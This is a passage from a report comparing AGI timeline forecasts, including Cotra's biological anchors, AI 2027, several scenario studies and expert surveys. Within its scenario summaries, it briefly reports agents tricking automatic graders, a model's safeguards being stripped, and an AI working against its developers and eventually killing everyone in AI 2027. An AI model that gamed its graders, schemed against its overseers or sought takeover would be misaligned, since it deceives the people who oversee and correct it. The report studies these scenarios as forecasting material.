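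For the other steps, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

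Unlike anything in Work/Technology 2050, this is an explicit reason to expect very powerful AI by a certain date, though with a probability of only about 50%. Someone who relied on it in 2020 could reasonably have left such AI out of about half their scenarios.

The 47% is the probability that somebody could afford the computation, and other obstacles might delay the system itself. Epoch AI suggests that the result could still serve as a soft upper limit on the date, because training one giant model is a brute-force method and a cleverer one might get there sooner. Karnofsky defends the estimate along these lines in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral judge, but he grants most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful.

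### How Cotra's date has moved

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. By 2026 even 2043 seemed late to the blogger Scott Alexander. His review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that Cotra was right on the main point, that AI would improve through ever more computation, but that her original date was about 20 years too late.

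Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. As a result, effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold they expected.

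A tenfold gain takes nearly 22 months at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one. Alexander estimates that about twelve such gains are needed, which would take some 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. This rough calculation ignores the later slowdowns in Cotra's model. In 2025, John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version and got a date of 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. But progress was faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve.

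Commentators still disagree about whether the biological part of the method worked. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

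If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI had arrived by early 2026, the reply has some merit. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and multiplying by 10.7 for each year gives the equivalent of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020's methods by then. That is close to the guess based on one human childhood and early adulthood, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight. But she was estimating the compute needed to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, and a system can meet Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI without doing that.

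The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach. He distrusted the biological comparisons, and he thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first. He was right to expect an earlier date, but the existing methods themselves improved so fast that no replacement had appeared when Alexander wrote.

Cotra underestimated the pace of progress, and faster progress makes AGI by 2050 more likely. It also makes forecasts of AGI in the 2030s look less bold than they did when the Millennium Project wrote its scenarios. But if one poorly researched number can move a date by 20 years, a slowdown in spending or algorithmic progress could make it later again.

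Cotra now expects things to happen much sooner. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already look much too cautious. She gives a 10% chance that AI will do all AI research without human help by the end of 2026, and considers this much more likely within three to five years. In Asterisk's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that AI able to sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Self-sufficiency is a harder test than AGI because AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. Trends in training compute are weak evidence of how quickly machines could take over that work.

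### Preparing for AGI in case it comes

Another argument for preparing early doesn't depend on AGI being likely. Glenn holds that the conditions under which AGI first develops will determine whether a later superintelligence benefits humanity, and that governments have paid little attention to those conditions. If so, a government that starts too late may not be able to correct its mistake. Kuusi and Heinonen say the scenarios have a similar aim, to find actions that would prepare humanity for AGI and also allow for superintelligence. Alexander adds that uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, because a forecast can be wrong in either direction.

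In the simplest case, preparing for AGI is worth the cost if the probability of AGI, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is greater than that cost. If the loss is 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough.

Timing makes the condition stricter. Suppose that preparation takes ten years and is useless until complete, and that a government in 2020 can start at once or wait until 2025. Starting at once helps only if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035. If AGI comes earlier, neither start is in time, and if it comes later, the 2025 start is early enough. Cotra's original figures give about a 39% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2050, or roughly 10% for any five years if spread evenly. An immediate start is then worthwhile if its extra cost is less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Cheap measures easily meet this condition when the possible loss is as large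 as Glenn fears. Measures that are expensive, or harmful if AGI doesn't come, need a higher probability to be worthwhile.

An argument that holds even if the chance of AGI is only 10%, or even 2%, is a strong reason to write a scenario with AGI in it. It can't justify putting AGI in every scenario, because preparing for AGI also has drawbacks if it never arrives, and only a scenario without AGI would reveal them. In A Mixed Bag, for example, education in science and engineering becomes less useful for finding work after 2035, because AGI learns faster than people do. A ministry that acted on this might cut back on such courses, and the country would be short of engineers if AGI still hadn't arrived by 2050. An independent agency to assess new technology, which the study's panel on government rated among the most effective actions, would be worth having whether or not AGI arrives.

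The best defence of the study is that its AGI scenarios filled a gap, since most earlier studies of the future of work, according to the Millennium Project, dealt only with narrow AI and robots. That is fair for a reader who consults both kinds of study, but the workshops that produced the study's list of actions started from these three scenarios, all of which include AGI.

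## Which other scenario studies treat general AI as certain, and which let its date vary?

Work/Technology 2050 includes AGI in all of its scenarios. The closest match among newer studies is AI 2027, a single story in which AI goes from automating software work to superintelligence within a year. Other studies include AGI in only some of their scenarios, and at least one major official projection leaves it out.

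The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar year-by-year story in 2021 about the period up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that story still read like a garbled but basically reasonable history four years later. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also helped to write AI 2027.)

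*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, places five scenarios on two axes: how fast AI improves, and how far a few developers control the most advanced systems. *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (Makridakis and Michailidis, 2025) describes four scenarios and, unusually, gives their probabilities. British officials wrote the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that ministries could test their policies against them.

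The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects how much EU governments will spend on pensions, health care and other age-related needs up to 2070, but it does not cover AGI.

| Study | Horizon | Scenarios with AGI | Date of AGI | Reason given | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work/Technology 2050 (Millennium Project, 2019) | 2050 | All three | 2030s | Brain research, better narrow AI, a race between companies | Preparation, basic income, politics |
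| AI 2027 (AI Futures Project, 2025) | 2027, with endings in the 2030s | Its only story | 2027 | AI automates AI research | Whether the leading developer slows down |
| Five scenarios (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) | 2029 to 2032 | Some | Late 2027 in Take-off, by a company's own claim; never in Plateau | AI speeds up AI research, or data and money run short | Concentration of developers, treaties, safety |
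| Four scenarios (Makridakis and Michailidis, 2025) | Mostly 2040 to 2050 | Three of four | None of their own | Older expert surveys, technical trends | Regulation, access, human control |
| AI Scenarios 2030 (Government Office for Science, 2026) | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Three of five | 2029 to 2030 | Recent progress continues or accelerates | Adoption, jobs, security, access, cooperation |
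| Ageing Report (European Commission, 2024) | 2070 | None | – | None | Population, employment, productivity |

The count of "three of five" for the British study depends on the definition of AGI. The officials grade AI by how much mental work it can do, and in three scenarios it can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as most people by 2030. That is AGI in the usual sense, though it might not pass Glenn's test of initiative and self-improvement.

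### How the Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios

The team settled its assumptions first and wrote the stories afterwards. Centre for Future Generations describes the procedure, which took from August 2024 to April 2025:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, such as a public backlash or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.
2. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.
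3. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster.
4. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.
5. They wrote these up year by year, revised them with the help of about 20 outside experts, and ended up with five scenarios that have two endings each.

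AGI is not one of the nine questions, so the team avoids an argument about how to define it. The closest questions are whether agents can reliably do multi-step tasks from ordinary jobs and whether AI can speed up AI research. In Take-off, a company announces that it has reached AGI, and the story continues even though experts disagree about whether it has.

The fourth step depends on judgement as well as arithmetic. The team gives four examples of combinations it ruled out, and these alone reduce the 512 to 210. One is an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which the team considers unrealistic. Another is a world where powerful open models (models that anyone can download) cause no large-scale misuse. The team considers that world plausible but left it out because misuse matters more for policy. The misuse of open models in the scenarios is therefore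 not evidence that they are dangerous. The team also chose not to give any likelihoods.

Each scenario's sequence of events comes from asking what would have to happen for a set of answers to come true. Plateau and Take-off both begin in mid-2025 with models that are good at coding and mathematics, where software can check their output automatically.

In Plateau, the slowest of the five scenarios, companies run out of high-quality text and rely more on training by trial and error with automatic graders. Agents learn to trick the graders, and every new field needs its own grader, so skill in one area doesn't carry over to others. Investors lose patience. In 2027 the leading company bets on a training run with five times more computation than any public model has used. In one ending, the result is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people regard AI as just another tool. In the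 other, the bet succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted copies for widespread cyberattacks.

In Take-off, the models grade each other's work, and this works even in subjects such as writing, where quality is harder to judge. By mid-2026 AI agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times faster because experiments still need scarce computing power. The pace of research has tripled by 2027, and the claim of AGI comes at the end of that year. By the summer of 2028 two companies have automated nearly all their research, and by 2030 AI runs entire organisations while people approve its recommendations.

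Plateau and Take-off differ little in computing power at first. The largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, before both rates decline. The more important difference is whether training with automatic graders produces general skills or only a collection of narrow ones. Researchers can test this without waiting for 2030, which makes it useful for a scenario study to isolate.

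Britain's Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software task that the best models could complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This rise is hard to reconcile with a plateau in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a later one. In the Office's own slow scenarios, the slowdown comes after 2028.

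### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence in one year

Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from the present and wrote their scenario one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and prepared separate forecasts of computing power, automated coding and the speed of later progress.

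The story depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI. At a fictional company called OpenBrain, it goes roughly like this:

1. In early 2026, AI assistants make progress on algorithms 50% faster.
2. In March 2027, AI outperforms the best human programmers. Progress is now about four times as fast as with people alone. It isn't faster still because experiments have to wait for chips.
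3. By September, AI is better than people at the research itself. The multiplier reaches about 50, so a week brings roughly a year's worth of progress.
4. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence.

Between the third and fourth steps, researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. If the committee continues the race, AI eventually kills everyone. If it slows down, people keep control, although a small group holds enormous power.

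The multiplier on research speed is the weakest part of the scenario because errors in it compound. If coding agents speed up research less than the scenario assumes, the next generation of agents arrives later, which also delays the speedup that generation would have provided.

The Centre's Take-off follows much the same path more slowly, but the two studies aren't independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the Centre's outside experts, and the Centre names Kokotajlo's 2021 story as one of its models, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

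### How the authors of AI 2027 revised their dates

AI 2027 is easy to check because its claims are precise. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, going from automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to 75%.

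Their forecasts moved more than that. In December 2025 they published a new model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

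Many people took this as a retreat. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complained that governments had been planning around a fantasy. Kokotajlo replied, in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the team's dates were already later than 2027 when the story came out. He had chosen 2027 as the most likely single year, which can be well before the date by which he thought the chance reached 50%. The defence is fair, but the title *AI 2027* did little to help readers notice the difference.

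The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to manage, so they added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. They also put real progress at 70–90% of the story's pace, and stressed that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows down.

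After a further revision, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the team had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the team put it above 50%. Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 had projected. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, but his figures describe everyday work, whereas tests with clear right answers tend to overstate AI's abilities.

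Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, had raised a similar doubt in a Guardian article, summarised in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He argued that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world before the scenario could come true, and that the world's inertia would delay any complete change in society.

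A superintelligence at the end of 2027 is still possible on these figures, but the authors changed their own dates by years within months. A government could reasonably use AI 2027 to check whether it would cope with very fast progress, but not as the only timetable to plan for.

### What each design gains and loses

Writers who tell a single story can go into detail. They have to say who controls the chips, what the president knows and which safety test fails, so readers can notice when a step makes no sense. But every added detail makes the story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Marcus had this in mind when he called AI 2027 conceivable but very unlikely to happen as told. Every detailed scenario in the other studies is also unlikely to happen as told, but those studies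 present several side by side, which makes it harder to mistake one for a forecast.

Work/Technology 2050 includes AGI in every scenario, so it can be used to compare policies for a world with AGI, but not to judge their downsides in a world without it. The British scenarios are more useful here because they come in pairs. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, which has equally capable AI, employers push people out of most tasks and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier form a similar pair with weaker AI. A ministry can therefore study the effects of better AI separately from the effects of how employers use it. The comparisons are imperfect because international cooperation and access to the best models also differ within each pair.

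None of the officials' five scenarios has AI that surpasses experts while most firms hardly use it. The officials generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, though they acknowledge that law, cost or distrust could prevent this. A scenario with a gap between the arrival of AGI and its general use would be useful to anyone interested in jobs.

Makridakis and Michailidis include a scenario without AGI but give it less weight than their own evidence supports. They assign a combined 70% to two scenarios in which AGI goes well, 20% to one in which it escapes human control, and 10% to Developmental Stagnation, in which AI stays narrow. Yet in the survey they cite for AGI's date, the estimated chance of AGI was 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Drawing a straight line between those points gives roughly 60% by 2050, the last year in their economic projections. That leaves about a 40% chance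 of a world still without AGI in 2050, four times what they assign.

The paper also describes narrow AI mostly as a loss, with trillions of dollars of "missed productivity" compared with a world that has AGI. Some of its examples of AGI at work, including traffic planning in Singapore, date from 2025, so it is unclear what the paper counts as AGI. The paper states that it was written with the language model Grok 3. Its scenarios are readable illustrations, but its probabilities deserve little weight.

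The Ageing Report considers only a narrow range of productivity growth. In its main projection, growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) settles at 0.8% a year. This implies that output per hour worked grows by about 1.2% a year and takes nearly 60 years to double. Alternative runs raise or lower productivity growth by a fraction of a percentage point. By comparison, in Licensed Utopia, one of the Centre's endings, the world economy grows by 7% a year and doubles in about ten years.

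The Commission has practical reasons for projecting a steady trend, since twenty-seven finance ministries need a common baseline and can agree on a trend more easily than on a date for AGI. Modest growth also doesn't strictly require AI to stay narrow, because AGI could arrive and spread slowly, or raise output much less than its supporters expect. But a reader can't tell which of these the Commission assumes, or whether it considered the question at all. Leaving AGI out of a projection to 2070 is a strong assumption about the next four decades, and it needs justification as much as assuming AGI in the 2030s does.

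The Centre for Future Generations gives four reasons for its Plateau scenario: good training data runs out, agents fail at long tasks, firms take years to adopt AI, and investors stop paying. These reasons are useful because each can turn out to be wrong. Anyone defending the Ageing Report's growth figures could start from this list, but would have to explain why the obstacles should last until 2070 when the Centre assumes they last only a few years.

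None of the studies has a scenario in which AGI first appears in the 2040s, after a long period of strong but narrow AI. In the newer scenario sets, AGI arrives by about 2030, at no stated date, or not at all within the story. In Work/Technology 2050, it arrives in the 2030s. The British officials come closest to this in a short outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, where they warn that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

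### Why a scenario of AI also needs a scenario of society

In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) use the history of the atomic bomb to argue that a set of AGI dates would still be incomplete. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used the bomb in August 1945, at the end of a world war. The Soviet Union then built its own, and the two blocs settled into the Cold War.

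Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science had been ready earlier and several countries had built atomic bombs in the early 1930s, amid economic depression, failing diplomacy and rising dictatorships. Hitler might have had them while he was rearming Germany, and Japan while it was expanding into China. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know whether fear would have prevented the war or desperate governments would have used the bombs at once. They argue that the same device could have had very different effects ten years earlier, so nobody could have predicted its effects from knowledge of the device alone.

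They conclude that researchers should write one set of scenarios for AI and another for the settings in which people will use it, then "inject" each AI scenario into each setting. Their worked example is software that finds hidden links between academic fields. It could start new projects in a university that already rewards joint research, but even an excellent version would achieve little where departments guard their territory.

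The thought experiment has a weak spot, because nobody can move the atomic bomb to the early 1930s and leave everything else in place. A bomb needs a huge industrial effort and neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932. A world with atomic bombs that early would have had different science and probably different governments. The authors accept that there is no direct evidence about events that never happened. Their conclusion depends only on the modest claim that timing and politics affect what a technology does, and the actual history of the bomb supports that well enough.

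They don't apply the method to AGI themselves. AGI appears only in their long-term period, 15 or more years ahead (2039 at the earliest). They describe one mostly positive version of it, with better teaching, diagnosis and city planning, and don't consider how it would differ in a poor or badly governed society.

OECD (2024) bases its four scenarios mainly on whether global AI governance achieves safety and responsibility, and whether it achieves inclusion and access. Each pair of British scenarios places the same level of AI in different economies. Work/Technology 2050 describes three societies in detail, but AGI arrives in the same decade in all of them.

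Trying other AI scenarios in those three societies would be an easy way to improve that study. In If Humans Were Free, for instance, savings from AGI help to pay for the basic income. If AI in that society were still narrow in 2050, the cooperative politics might survive, but governments would have to fund part of the basic income some other way.

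## When do experts expect general AI?

Recent estimates give general AI an even chance of arriving by dates ranging from about 2028 to the late 2050s, depending on who answers and what counts as general. Some researchers think it already exists, while respondents in one large survey gave an even chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2098. When the Millennium Project wrote Work/Technology 2050, fewer estimates were available, and most were later than today's.

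### What scenario writers could have cited before 2019

The most convenient source for a study set in 2050 was a 2012–2013 poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Makridakis and Michailidis's survey figures for AGI appear to come from the same poll.

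Only 170 people replied to the survey, and about two thirds of them had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. A short version of the survey came out in 2014, so the Millennium Project's staff could have read it before drafting their scenarios.

Two later surveys gave less support to a mid-century date. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polled machine-learning researchers in 2016, and their forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. A survey by Gruetzemacher and others in 2018 gave the same odds for a roughly similar milestone by 2068.

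By the time the final report appeared in 2019, one survey supported even odds of AGI by 2050, and two others put even odds more than a decade later. None put the median in the 2030s, where all three of the study's scenarios place AGI. These surveys would have justified placing AGI in the 2030s in one scenario, or perhaps two, but not all three.

Forecasters with a proven record first took up the question in 2022, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organiser was the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) exchanged arguments in teams and revised their estimates. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports their median probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

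| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this particular question, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Both groups gave a much lower figure when the organisers later asked more directly about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports medians for 2070 of 13% among the superforecasters and 25% among the experts. The tournament is therefore good evidence that the two groups disagreed in 2022, but weaker evidence for any particular arrival date for general AI.

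### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. Katja Grace has led all four rounds. The team invites every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals, doesn't mention risk in the invitation, and pays participants.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces part of the questionnaire. Some participants estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to take over every occupation in full. (Müller and Bostrom also used the name HLMI, but for their much easier test.)

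*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. In the journal version, their combined forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues without disruption. The corresponding years for automating all occupations were 2037 and 2116.

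The latest round ran in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. These respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation of occupations by 2098.

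The date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round:

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

(The journal version of the 2023 survey has 2060 for the 2022 round.)

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' estimate of the time left until HLMI fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed in the meantime, so the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. Most of that shift happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could come from asking different people. But the date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the team surveyed the same number of venues.

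The date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098, but it is still 56 years later than the date for HLMI. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation as well. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it.

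The dates 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey. Scenario writers who cite only the earlier one will make AGI by 2050 look more likely than not, while citing only the later one will make it look remote.

Both dates concern what machines could do, not when AGI will be in general use. HLMI combines two of the events from the accounting example: the arrival of a system that can do the work and the point when it costs less than labour. As for the question about occupations, an accountant might still have a job long after her occupation had become automatable.

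The answers were 21 months old when they were published, and they predate every AI model released in 2025 and 2026. The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

### The June 2026 panel

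The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, covers answers from 20 April to 11 May.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

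1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise as workers get better tools.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The first condition is very strict because of the word "every". A system could beat nine out of ten accountants, lawyers and programmers and still not count as AGI if it fell short in, say, child psychotherapy. The second condition is lenient, because a system that did the work of an $80,000-a-year accountant for $400,000 a year would qualify, though few firms would buy it. AGI in this sense could therefore arrive well before it became cheaper than labour.

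The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. These are only indirect estimates of when AGI might arrive, because agreement could come later than the technology, as Glenn's dispute with Chen and colleagues suggests.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement comes, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. They were much more sceptical than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but on this question the difference has disappeared.

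The year 2050 is the even-odds date only within the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century. For even odds overall, the probability within those cases has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057.

This date is later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though HLMI is harder to achieve because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers. The definitions therefore can't explain the difference, but who was asked and how the questions were worded might.

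The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, using a scale of technologies devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 70% in total for an effect at least as large as electricity's. Superforecasters put that total at about 66%.

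Panellists who had answered the same question nine months earlier now expected somewhat more. Their average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

The experts' dates for AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). Together with these answers, that suggests they see roughly even odds that AI that isn't AGI will change society as much as electricity did by 2040. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Still, Work/Technology 2050 has no scenario of this kind, even though the panel seems to consider it the most likely course for the 2030s.

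The panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked slow. When the survey opened, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The 70 minutes that Huxiu gives for the later GPT-6 Astra presumably comes from a different set of tasks. The experts' median forecast for when AI would reach eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

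The definition of AGI covers every desk job, so one fast result on software doesn't show that the forecast date is wrong. But the panel's answers couldn't take into account the events of the next six months, when several other forecasters moved their dates.

### The latest dates from forecasters and AI companies

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, Anthony (2020) asked when the first general AI system would arrive. The central estimate was November 2030 in late July 2026. Nine months earlier, it was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. In October 2022, it was 2040.

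Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, requires a single piece of software that can, among other things, pass for human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The judges in the conversation try to expose it as a machine, and can send images and audio as well as text. These tests are hard, but a system could pass them and still be expensive and bad at accounting.

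The forecast date for an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, was September 2027. In October 2022 it was 2028, so it has hardly changed, while the date for the harder question has moved by about ten years. The forecasters seem to have changed their minds mainly about how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to the kind described in the harder question.

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They all expect this in 2027. The second is AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35–65% chance before 2028. Only the second corresponds to AGI,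 since a system could be superb at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

These dates had moved a long way in under three months. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median date for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. The main reason for the change was a report by METR on Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI.

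Lifland and his co-authors turned this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Changing a forecast after such a surprise was reasonable. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check a number on which much of the change depended. Zvi is less confident about 2027, but would still be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

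Leaders of AI companies also give early dates, though usually for something other than AGI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that his company's internal goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

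The statements by Clark, Altman and Brockman include one probability, one company target and one hint, but no date by which AI could do most professional work. All three know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have investors and customers to persuade.

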